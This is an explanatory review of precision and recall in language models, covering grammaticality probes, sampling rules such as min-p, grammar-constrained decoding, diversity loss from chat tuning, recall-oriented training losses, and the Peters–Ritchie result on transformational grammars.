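The unpaired rows give the chance that a random good sentence scores higher than a random bad one. If the scores of good and bad sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, a value of 0.58 allows a cut-off with precision and recall of about 0.56 each, close to what Leivada, Günther and Dentella found. A value of 0.79, the best on BLiMP, allows about 0.72 each, but the model would still accept more than a quarter of the bad sentences.

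Several checks suggest that the probe detects something other than probability. Its scores correlate only moderately with the model's probabilities (between 0.09 and 0.47), and adding probability as an input did not consistently improve it. On pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", it did worse than probability, as a detector of grammar should. A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in six other languages. For the largest Gemma model, it scored 0.83 on Swedish, compared with 0.66 for probability. Wang and colleagues also asked the same models directly, after giving them a few examples, and the probe beat their answers on every collection, so the models' states contain information about grammar that their answers don't reflect.

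Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe's direction is the difference between the average final-layer states of good and bad sentences, and a new sentence counts as good if its state lies on the good side. They trained the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. They counted it as working on a set if it beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, which is a low bar. It worked on only 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model but on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

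In their most useful experiment, they trained the probe on grammatical sentences to which the model gave low probability and ungrammatical sentences to which it gave high probability. A probe that had only learned to detect probability would then misclassify the test sentences or do no better than guessing. The largest fall in average accuracy for any model was 3.2 percentage points. In another experiment, the signal appeared at the word where a sentence goes wrong but not at the word before.

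Probes trained on grammar separated it less clearly from meaning. They worked on 56% of the grammar tests and about 11% of the tests of properties such as plausibility and truth.

Li and Kim also found that a probe with a fixed cut-off generally did worse than comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. When both methods could compare pairs, the probe trailed by up to 13 points in small models and led by up to 7 in large ones. Wang and colleagues got better results from probes, probably because they picked the best layer for each model, usually one in the middle, and trained on tens of thousands of sentences. Li and Kim always used the last layer and 1,600 sentences. In both studies, the researchers trained the probe on sentences they had labelled as good or bad, and neither study shows that a model uses the information the probe picks up when it writes.

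### Later models

The bias towards "yes" was weaker in GPT-4. In September 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada gave GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, 40 sentences from four of the harder phenomena in their original test. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024) reports that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, against 76% for people. It accepted 93.5% of the good sentences, which means that it also accepted about a third of the bad ones. This gives a recall of about 0.94 and a precision of about 0.74, compared with a precision of 0.53 for text-davinci-003. GPT-4 was the only chatbot above chance on bad sentences, but its lead over people came entirely from the good ones. It also changed its answer slightly more often than people did, 12.5% of the time against 9.6%. The test sentences had been online for months, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them.

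The probabilities of good and bad sentences overlap in GPT-2 from 2019, in text-davinci-003 and in open models from 2025. Hu and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect that a better model would remove this overlap. Even a model that predicted real text perfectly would assign a higher probability to a common mistake than to a rare, correct sentence.

To check their training data, Wang and colleagues also asked a recent chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge 5,000 of the original sentences and 5,000 of the damaged ones. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged copies, which puts both precision and recall at about 0.94. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so they may come from a single measurement. Perfect scores were unlikely, since some of the originals contain mistakes and a sentence can still be correct after losing a word. Random damage is also much easier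 to spot than a missing verb in a centre-embedded sentence, so the result is weak evidence about the constructions that the GPT-3 models failed on.

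## How the sampling rule trades recall for precision

At each step, a neural language model gives a probability for each possible next word, and a separate rule uses these probabilities to pick one. Changing the rule changes precision and recall without retraining the model. The simplest rule, plain sampling, draws each word with exactly the probability the model gives it. Most text generators adjust the probabilities first, usually to make unlikely words rarer or impossible.

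### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Suppose a text consists of 20 steps, and at each step four words can correctly come next. The model gives these words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, in the same proportions as speakers use them, and spreads the other 0.03 evenly over 30 wrong words. The probability that plain sampling produces a text with no wrong words is $0.97^{20}$, or about 0.54. Plain sampling has a recall by support of 1 because it can produce every correct text.

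Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 makes likely words more likely, and one above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which almost eliminates the wrong words and raises precision over 20 steps to 0.998. Recall by support stays at 1 because no probability falls to zero, so it doesn't reflect how rarely the model now uses less likely words. The fourth word appears at least once in about 65% of speakers' texts, compared with 13% of the model's. At a temperature of 2, the wrong words together get 34% of the probability at every step, and precision falls to 0.0002.

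Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable words, gives the rest zero probability and rescales. Setting $k$ to 4 keeps exactly the correct words here, but at a step with only one correct word it would also keep three wrong ones.

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, varies the number of words it keeps at each step. It adds up the words' probabilities, starting with the most probable word, and stops once the total reaches a preset share. With a share of 0.9, the first two words total 0.80 and the third brings the total to 0.92, so the rule keeps three words. Precision becomes 1, but at each step the kept words cover only 0.92/0.97 of what speakers would say. Over 20 steps, the rule can still produce about 0.35 of the correct texts, weighted by probability.

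| Sampling rule | Words kept | Precision over 20 steps | Recall by support over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 34 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Temperature 2 | 34 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Nucleus at 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Nucleus at 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No single setting suits every step, so the last row does not offer a way around the trade-off. After "My sister is called", thousands of names are correct, and keeping a 0.95 share of the probability excludes the rarest ones, which together make up roughly 5% of use. None of these rules helps when the model gives a wrong word a high probability, because they select words only by probability.

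### Forward and reverse KL

The forward KL divergence takes the speakers' distribution as its first argument, and the reverse takes the model's. In the example, plain sampling has a forward divergence of $-\ln 0.97$, or 0.030 nats per word. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 has an infinite forward divergence because it removes the fourth word, which speakers sometimes use. The reverse divergence is infinite for plain sampling, which produces words that speakers in the example never use, and 0.053 nats per word for nucleus sampling.

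Researchers therefore call the forward divergence recall-like and the reverse divergence precision-like. However, a very low forward divergence also guarantees high precision, by the bound for the artificial grammars.

Training on likelihood minimises the forward divergence, so it penalises omitting good text far more than producing bad text. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* that users care more about bad text, because one bad text leaves a poor impression, while they may not notice that the model can't produce a particular sentence, especially if it can produce a close variant.

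### Testing the trade-off on GPT-2

Meister and colleagues tested whether sampling rules trade recall for precision. They applied five rules, including temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, at many settings to two sizes of GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. At each position in a set of web texts, they compared the model's probabilities, as adjusted by the rule, with those of GPT-J, which is about 50 times larger than the smallest models tested. They also compared the adjusted probabilities with the word that came next in the text.

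The main measures were forward and reverse cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that one distribution gives to words drawn from the other. The forward version is ordinary log loss, and the reverse version swaps the two distributions. As the sampling rules departed further from plain sampling, forward cross-entropy generally rose and reverse cross-entropy fell, which is consistent with trading recall for precision.

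The evidence for the loss of recall is stronger than the evidence for the gain in precision. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when a model always picks the reference's most likely word, so almost any rule that concentrates probability on likely words will lower it. The reverse KL divergence also penalizes lost variety, and it rose as the rules became stricter, while reverse cross-entropy fell.

They also generated 1,000 texts per setting and scored them with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of machine texts resembles human ones. Intermediate settings scored best, not those with the lowest reverse cross-entropy. With GPT-J as the reference, reverse KL correlated strongly with MAUVE (rank correlations of −0.73 to −0.80, negative because low divergence goes with high scores), while reverse cross-entropy barely correlated with it (−0.11 to 0.08). With real text as the reference,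 the recall-like measures tracked MAUVE better than reverse KL did for two of the three models and somewhat better for the third. The study had no human judges.

### What people found in GPT-2's output

Judgments of GPT-2's sentences give an idea of its precision under different rules. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, used plain sampling from the smallest GPT-2 to complete sentences such as "The employees understood the contract". Three linguists each checked 80 completions of a different type of sentence. They judged 61–66% fully well-formed, and another 9–19% well-formed apart from errors in punctuation or characters. Small error rates per word are enough to explain these figures, because they add up over a sentence.

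*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) tests the largest GPT-2 with top-k sampling (k = 40). It examines words that GPT-2 invented, which the model can't have copied. Of these, 96% were well-formed, compared with 99% of new words in human text, and 94% appeared in a grammatical context, compared with 97%. The mistakes included "752th" and "watchmakers's".

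Top-k sampling also made the models produce fewer new word sequences than people did. In human text from Wikipedia, 6% of two-word sequences and 31% of three-word sequences had not occurred in the training text. For models trained on Wikipedia, the shares were 2–3% and 17–22%. With plain sampling, the models produced more new sequences than people did. McCoy and colleagues tried 12 sampling methods, and every change that raised novelty also lowered quality.

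The measure of quality was the perplexity of the generated text under another model. This is a rough measure because repetitive text also has low perplexity. By this measure, nucleus sampling at 0.95 brought GPT-2 closest to human text. Its perplexity was 93.7, against 89.4 for human text, and its score for repeating earlier text was 4.41, against 4.47.

### The dispute over min-p sampling

Min-p sampling sets its cut-off relative to the most probable word. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it in four steps:

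1. Find the probability of the most probable word, $p_{\max}$.
2. Multiply it by a preset number, usually 0.05 to 0.1.
3. Remove every word whose probability is below the result.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a word.

In the four-word example, a min-p setting of 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.05, which keeps exactly the correct words. Min-p's advantage should appear at high temperatures. At a temperature of 2, nucleus sampling at 0.9 has to include 22 of the 30 wrong words to reach 90% of the probability, and precision over 20 steps is 0.002. Min-p still keeps only the four correct words, because each wrong word has less than a tenth of the top word's probability. The rarer correct words also become more common, so variety rises with no loss of precision. Nguyen and colleagues give a real example, a sentence about a rainbow in which the next word should be "light". A temperature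 of 3 cuts that word's probability from 98.3% to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling raises it only to 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9%.

"Turning Up the Heat: Min-p Sampling for Creative and Coherent LLM Outputs" concluded that min-p improves quality and diversity together. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for a talk in 2025. On school maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.9% with min-p and 27.7% with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1, and 18.4% and 0.7% at 1.5. Both methods did best at 0.7, where nucleus sampling was slightly ahead, with 36.1% against 35.2%. On graduate-level science questions at a temperature of 3, min-p scored 24.6% and nucleus sampling scored 0.5%, but random guessing among the four options would average 25%.

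They also asked people to rate the quality and diversity of stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings from the 54 people who passed the attention checks, for stories generated with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05.

| Temperature | Quality, plain | Quality, nucleus | Quality, min-p | Diversity, plain | Diversity, nucleus | Diversity, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
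| 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, showed that the original paper had left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. They separately tested the 12 comparisons in this table between min-p and another rule, and five favoured min-p at the 5% level. After they corrected for running 12 tests, only one still did, the comparison with plain sampling on quality at a temperature of 3.

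They then ran the maths problems on nine models, in both raw and instruction-tuned versions, with 31 temperatures and six settings each for top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling. With equal tuning, min-p did about as well as the other rules. In a second run with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher on only two models.

Nguyen and colleagues have since added the missing ratings and kept their conclusion. Min-p has the highest average for both quality and diversity at all three temperatures. But the differences are mostly small, and people rated only three stories per setting, so a good or bad story could account for them. The first rating study also applied temperature after removing words, so nucleus sampling avoided the problem min-p is meant to solve. A second study applied temperature first, and min-p led only at settings that scored lower than other available settings. The evidence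 supports the modest claim that min-p limits the damage at high temperatures, but not that it beats a well-tuned rival at the settings that give the best text.

Comparisons on newer models also find small differences. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports 200 human comparisons of two recent rules on texts from Llama 3 and Qwen3. People preferred the paper's own rule 75 times and the other 67 times, with 58 ties, which is not a significant difference. *XTC* (2026) tests a rule that removes top choices instead of unlikely words. Two AI judges found less repetition in texts by Gemma 3 27B and no significant change in overall quality, but a test of only 24 pairs of texts could have missed a moderate loss of quality. Chat tuning, which reduces variety, may also make the choice of sampling rule matter less.

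### Grammar-constrained decoding

For program code and data formats, a program can check which next words are legal, so a generator doesn't have to infer this from their probabilities. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser follows the text as the model writes it. At each step, it sets the probability of every word that would make a legal ending impossible to zero and rescales the rest. Every finished output is therefore well-formed, so precision, measured as the share of finished outputs that are well-formed, is 1. Some outputs never finish, however. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that constrained models can fall into endless repetition, and that smaller models do so more often.

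Masking also changes how often the legal strings appear. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that generates three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The legal strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have probability 1/3. But both first digits are legal, so masking leaves them at 1/2 each. If the first digit is 1, only 100 is possible, so that string gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

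In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show the effect on a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allows 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1, the model's strings ended in 1 only 30% of the time. About half the time, the model began with 0, which left 00000 as the one string the grammar allowed.

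The exact remedy is to multiply each word's probability by the chance that the model would finish the string legally from there without the mask. If the model picks digits at random, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 1/17 instead of 1/2. Measures based on support do not detect this error, because masking leaves exactly the 17 legal strings possible. The overlap between the correct distribution and the masked one, which is the measure with $\lambda = 1$, is only 0.56.

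Nobody can compute exactly the chance that a large model will finish legally, so researchers estimate it. Park and colleagues record the dead ends that earlier samples ran into and adjust later samples accordingly. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small classifier to predict from the parser's state whether the model will finish legally. Using Mistral 7B, they measured the forward KL divergence from the correct distribution on 14 small grammars. With masking alone, the divergence averaged 0.16 nats and ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. Their simplest classifier with access to the parser's state lowered the average to 0.04, though it did worse than masking on two of the grammars.

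Masking can also lower the share of correct answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 500 competition maths problems. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0% correctly with an ordinary prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the required format, and 47.6% when masking enforced it. Across the six models, enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points beyond the effect of the prompt.

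Reddy and colleagues blame the rescaling. If the legal words have a total probability of $\alpha$ at some step, masking shifts the sampling distribution away from the model's own by $\log(1/\alpha)$, measured as a reverse KL divergence. A model likely to begin with "The answer is" gives an opening brace very little probability, so the first step alone causes a large shift. But part of this shift is unavoidable. If every legal answer starts with a brace, forcing one doesn't change the relative probabilities of the legal answers.

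Much of the loss probably comes from the lack of room for working. The format in the example has one slot, for the final answer. Asked for $x$ in $3(2x-1) = 81$, the constrained model gave 27, which is the intermediate value of $2x-1$, instead of the correct answer, 14. Letting the 14-billion-parameter model write a free draft first, then applying the mask to a second version, raised its score from 47.6% to 58.6%.

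## Chat tuning: text closer to human writing, with less variety

A parser can check program code, but no program can check whether a person might have written a given story or news article, so researchers compare a sample of the model's texts with a sample of human ones. Precision is the share of model texts that resemble human texts in the sample, and recall is the share of human texts that resemble model texts in the sample. Using this method, Le Bronnec and colleagues found that chatbots had higher precision and lower recall than the models they were built from.

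A chatbot starts as a model pre-trained only to continue text from a huge collection. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good replies (instruction tuning), and often on people's judgments of which of two replies is better (preference training).

### From images to text

The method comes from research on image generators. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two models trained on photographs of faces. One produced reasonable faces but too many dark images, and the other produced more varied images with more visible flaws. The usual score, a single distance between generated and real images, was nearly the same for both (65 and 62).

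They therefore proposed measuring two quantities, precision and recall, and the formulas with the adjustable number $\lambda$ come from their paper. To estimate them, they used an image-recognition network to turn each image into a point, then sorted the real and generated points together into 20 clusters. A cluster with many real images and few generated ones lowers recall, and the reverse lowers precision. They also tried this on text, and a sample's recall rose, as it should, when they added more classes of text to it.

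In 2019, Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the clusters with an estimate of the region that each set of images occupies. Le Bronnec and colleagues later adapted this version to text.

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues had already brought the idea of comparing whole distributions to text in 2021 with MAUVE, the score that Meister and colleagues used to test sampling rules. MAUVE also turns texts into points and clusters them. It then mixes the human distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ in varying proportions and measures how far each is from the mixture:

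$$M_\pi = \pi P + (1-\pi)Q, \qquad a_\pi = e^{-D(Q\,\|\,M_\pi)}, \qquad b_\pi = e^{-D(P\,\|\,M_\pi)}.$$

Varying $\pi$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical.

Because MAUVE is a single number, it can't show whether a model falls short on precision or recall. Le Bronnec and colleagues demonstrated this with a reference set of news articles, half world news and half sport. One imitation contained only world news, so its precision, measured by support, is 1 and its recall is 0.5. The other was split equally among world news, sport, business and science, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. MAUVE gave both almost the same score.

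In both comparisons, one distribution covers exactly half of the other, and only the roles of reference and imitation differ. In the formula, swapping $P$ and $Q$ reflects the curve across its diagonal, which leaves the area unchanged.

### Drawing balls around texts

Le Bronnec and colleagues' procedure has five steps.

1. Draw 4,000 human texts at random from a collection, and generate 4,000 texts with the model.
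2. Run every text through GPT-2 Large and use the numbers in its last layer as the text's position in a space with many dimensions.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points differ most. Keep enough directions to retain 90% of the variance.
4. Draw a ball around each human text that reaches as far as its fourth nearest neighbour among the human texts. Do the same for the model texts among themselves.
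5. Count the model texts that fall inside at least one human ball, and the human texts that fall inside at least one model ball.

If $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are the human points, $m_1, \dots, m_N$ the model points, and $B(\cdot)$ the ball around a point, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[m_i \in \bigcup_j B(h_j)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[h_i \in \bigcup_j B(m_j)\Big].$$

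The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In a small example, five human texts and five model texts lie on a line, so each ball is an interval. For simplicity, each ball reaches only to the nearest neighbour. Each human text is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so its ball extends 1 in both directions. Four of the model texts are 0.5 away from their nearest neighbours, and the fifth is 1 away.

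| | Positions | Region covered by the balls | Texts inside the other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 0 to 4 and 7 to 10 | 2, 3 |
| Model | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 |

Four of the five model texts are in the human region, so precision is 0.8. Two of the five human texts are in the model's region, so recall is 0.4. The model misses the whole group at 8 and 9, as well as the text at 1, which is at the edge of the group it does imitate.

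With 4,000 texts and balls that extend to the fourth-nearest neighbour, each ball contains on average 4/4,000 of the probability. A new human text from the same collection therefore falls inside four human balls on average. Some new texts will fall inside none, so even a perfect model would score a little below 1. Using more neighbours widens the balls and pushes both scores towards 1, so scores are comparable only if the settings are the same. Le Bronnec and colleagues chose 4,000 texts because the scores levelled off at about 3,000.

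### Results for Llama-2, Mistral, Vicuna and Pythia

In the first task, each model continued a web article from its first ten words. Le Bronnec and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the chat version of each, Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version, and Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-2 7B. The tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than the pre-trained ones. Larger models had higher recall.

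The differences were moderate. Precision ranged from roughly 0.32 to 0.42 across the models, and recall from roughly 0.70 to 0.80. Repeating the measurement with new samples of human and model texts gave a standard deviation of about 0.02 for precision and 0.01 for recall. The gap between tuned and pre-trained models is therefore unlikely to be noise, though some gaps between individual models could be. The two groups had similar MAUVE scores.

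Le Bronnec and colleagues used the same sampling settings within each family, so a lower temperature can't explain the gap between Llama-2 and its chat version. Comparisons across families are less reliable because the temperature was 1 for the Pythia models (all pre-trained), 0.6 for Llama-2 and 0.7 for Mistral.

The second task was to write short Wikipedia-style biographies after seeing between one and about a dozen examples. The reference set was 6,637 introductions from articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as good or featured. Pre-trained models again had higher recall. More examples raised the precision of all the models and, up to a plateau, the recall of the tuned ones. Varied examples in the prompt can therefore recover part of the variety that chat tuning removes.

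Given a single example, the tuned Mistral model kept writing about the same few people, among them Marie Curie. Its recall was low, and its precision was very low because the reference set contains few scientists. So tuning does not always raise precision. Llama-2 7B, given 11 examples, wrote about a philologist, two footballers and a rapper, but made many errors. For example, it wrote that one of the footballers died in 1995 and that he helped manage a club to promotion in 2007.

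On the biographies, recall correlated across models with the share of four-word sequences that were distinct (0.93), while precision did not (0.00). MAUVE correlated more with precision (0.78) than with recall (0.32), so it mostly reflected precision here.

The third task used 50 creative prompts, such as "Write a limerick about a funny event." The task had no human reference set, so Le Bronnec and colleagues used one chatbot's texts as the reference for another's.

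| Model | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama-2 70B Chat | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna 7B | Llama-2 70B Chat | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The first two rows compare the same two models, with each serving as the reference in turn. Sajjadi and colleagues proved that, for their measure, swapping the model and the reference swaps precision and recall, and the numbers here match that pattern to within 0.01. Almost everything Mistral wrote resembled something by Llama-2, but Mistral covered only about five sixths of Llama-2's range. The table doesn't show which model wrote better, since the reference is another model's output.

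### How tuning narrows a model's output

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a score, the reward $r(x)$, that predicts their choices. In a common version, the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If $Q_0$ is the model before this stage, training looks for a new model $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[r(x)] - \tau\, D(Q\,\|\,Q_0).$$

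The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the old model, and the number $\tau$ sets its strength. The best possible solution is

$$Q(x) = \frac{Q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}}{\sum_y Q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the old model gives two good replies equally often and 60% of people prefer the first, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If $\tau$ is 1, the new model gives the first reply 60% of the time. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the first reply 98% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer the second.

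This calculation also shows why precision rises. A reply that wins one comparison in ten against the first has odds of 9 to 1 against it, and setting $\tau$ to 0.1 turns these into about 3.5 billion to 1. Preference training can remove bad replies very effectively, but it treats slightly less popular ones similarly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Chakraborty and colleagues that training on a single reward can make majority preferences almost totally dominant.

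The penalty does little to protect variety, because it is a reverse KL divergence, the precision-like kind. If the old model had 1,000 equally likely replies and the new one dropped half of them, the reverse divergence would be only 0.69 nats, while the forward divergence would be infinite. The reward doesn't protect variety either, since people judge replies in pairs and never see whether the model gives everyone the same answer.

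Preference training can't be the only cause, however, because Vicuna shows the same pattern and was trained with instruction tuning instead. Ordinary training on a narrow set of example replies also teaches a model to produce a narrow range of replies.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates the effects of the tuning stages using Olmo 3, a model family with a copy released after each stage. It compares 13 models on 15 tasks with four measures of diversity. Each stage affected diversity differently, and the same tuning method had different effects depending on the data the model had already trained on. Measuring a finished chatbot therefore can't show which stage reduced its recall.

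The paper also cites earlier evidence that the loss of variety extends beyond web articles and biographies. Tuned models give more uniform summaries, reasoning and open-ended answers than their pre-trained versions, and language models' outputs are less diverse than the results of a basic web search. People who write with a model's help also produce less varied content.

### What the scores leave out

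The scores depend on the network that turns texts into points. Le Bronnec and colleagues repeated the biography measurements with five other networks and compared the scores with those from GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.99 for both precision and recall with the closely related GPT-2 XL, but 0.85 for precision and 0.67 for recall with RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing words rather than continue text. A ranking of models by recall could therefore change with the network.

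Isolated texts can also distort the scores, because their balls are large. In the example on the line, suppose the model's last text moves from 4.5 to 6. It is now further from the nearest human text, so it is a worse imitation. But the nearest other model text is 2.5 away, so its ball stretches from 3.5 to 8.5 and covers the human text at 8. Recall rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and precision stays at 0.8. Similarly, an isolated human text can raise precision by making the human region too large.

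A related problem is that the method largely ignores how often a model writes each kind of text. Suppose 3,995 of a chatbot's 4,000 texts are nearly the same kind of answer, and the other five are scattered widely over everything else that people write. The five have distant neighbours and therefore huge balls, which could cover most of the human texts and make recall high. The measured drops in recall may therefore understate how much variety tuning removes.

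High precision also doesn't mean that the texts are true. The biography of the footballer who helped to manage a club 12 years after his death would count as a hit if it resembled those of real footballers, because the procedure doesn't check dates. And a good text counts as a miss if the reference set has nothing like it, as with Mistral's biographies of scientists.

To check whether the scores matched judgments of quality, Le Bronnec and colleagues had a chatbot, GPT-3.5, instead of people, rate each biography for coherence, interest and resemblance to Wikipedia. Its ratings correlated with precision among the pre-trained models. The researchers left the tuned models out of this comparison because GPT-3.5 rated them all highly. No human ratings therefore support the comparison between pre-trained and tuned models, which matters most here.

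Low recall isn't always a fault. Web text includes spam, insults and unfinished notes, and developers tune chatbots partly to stop them producing such text. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", which counts only differences in meaning among outputs that are good enough. The outputs of preference-tuned models varied less in vocabulary and sentence structure, especially when the models were trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. But a model can lose variety overall and still offer more good options. For example, a pre-trained model might give 100 different answers, 20 of them good, while a tuned model gives 50 different answers, 40 of them good.

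### Training for recall

If training causes the loss of variety, a different training objective might restore some of it. Ordinary training weights every word of the example texts equally. Verine and colleagues show that several published alternatives, designed to improve quality, favour precision over recall. One of them, GOLD, multiplies the penalty for each word by the square root of the probability the model already gives that word. A word with a probability of 0.01 then counts only about a seventh as much as one with a probability of 0.5, so the model learns little from unusual wording.

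Verine and colleagues reversed this. Their c-Div loss multiplies the penalty by $q^{-0.4}$, so the unlikely word counts about five times as much as the likely one. Their $\lambda$-PR loss ignores words whose probability is already above a cut-off. They tested the losses by training Olmo-1B, a small open model, to write stories from prompts. The scores are percentages, computed with the method of Le Bronnec and colleagues.

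| Training loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| $\lambda$-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |

GOLD gave the model almost perfect precision but made its output almost completely repetitive. The $\lambda$-PR loss raised recall by more than a third while barely lowering precision, but precision fell much more in larger models. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, $\lambda$-PR raised recall from 8.1 to 19.0 and lowered precision from 77.4 to 59.9. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9 and precision fell from 83.3 to 57.1. Recall on this task is far below the 70 to 80 percent on web articles, which is another reason not to compare scores across tasks.

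Verine and colleagues defined the two scores differently for a task in which a model writes short Python programs to solve maths problems. Precision is the chance that a single program is correct, and recall is how much the chance of at least one correct program rises with 100 attempts. With c-Div, Olmo-1B's recall rose from 36.6 to 46.1, but only because its precision fell from 42.0 to 30.1. Its chance of success in 100 attempts, which is the sum of the two scores, fell from 78.6% to 76.2%. c-Div did help the instruction-tuned Llama, whose chance of success in 100 attempts rose from 47.8% to 51.6%.

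Raising the temperature doesn't work as well as such training. On the Python task, Olmo-1B with ordinary training reached its highest recall, 47%, at a temperature of 1.6, with a precision of 20%. With c-Div and no change in temperature, its recall was 50% and its precision 21%. Verine and colleagues also found that their losses can make training less stable than the ordinary loss does. The losses apply to training on example texts, so they could replace the ordinary loss in instruction tuning. They don't change the reward that narrows a model's output in preference training.

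## Generators that can learn too many languages

Precision has so far concerned the wrong sentences a model produces in one language. Linguists also call a theory of grammar or a learning machine "too powerful" when it fits languages that no human could acquire. This is a failure of precision over languages, and it can occur without any failure of precision over sentences.

The toy language's ten words form 1,000 possible strings, so $2^{1000}$ sets of strings could count as a language. A learner that memorises a list can reproduce any of these sets with a precision and recall of 1, but it excludes no language. Conversely, a theory that allows only one grammar can still be imprecise. If that grammar generates all 1,000 strings, its precision on the toy language is 0.004.

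### What Peters and Ritchie proved

In the 1960s Chomsky's theory described a sentence in two stages. Phrase-structure rules built a deep structure, and rules called transformations then moved, copied or deleted parts of it. In "Their sitting down promises to steady the canoe", the deep structure contained "their sitting down" twice, as the subject of "promises" and as the subject of "steady". A transformation deleted the second copy.

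In 1973 Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie published a proof that transformational grammars can generate any language whose sentences a computer can list. Linguists had tried to limit the theory by allowing a transformation to delete only material identical to something that stays, or material from a short fixed list. The proof works despite this limit. Stirk (1990), in *The Continuing Importance of Peters and Ritchie*, restates it for linguists and shows that even very simple phrase-structure rules are enough. The construction imitates an arbitrary rewriting grammar, which changes one line of symbols into the next until only words remain:

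1. The phrase-structure rules produce nested clauses full of random symbols. Some of these happen to spell out a complete derivation of the other grammar, with one line in each clause.
2. Starting from the innermost clause, a transformation applies one of the other grammar's rules to the first line.
3. The next transformation compares the result with the line in the clause above. If they match, it deletes one copy, which the limit on deletion permits.
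4. If they don't match, a boundary symbol stays in the string, and the theory doesn't count such a string as a sentence.
5. After the last line, further transformations clear away the leftovers, and only the sentence remains.

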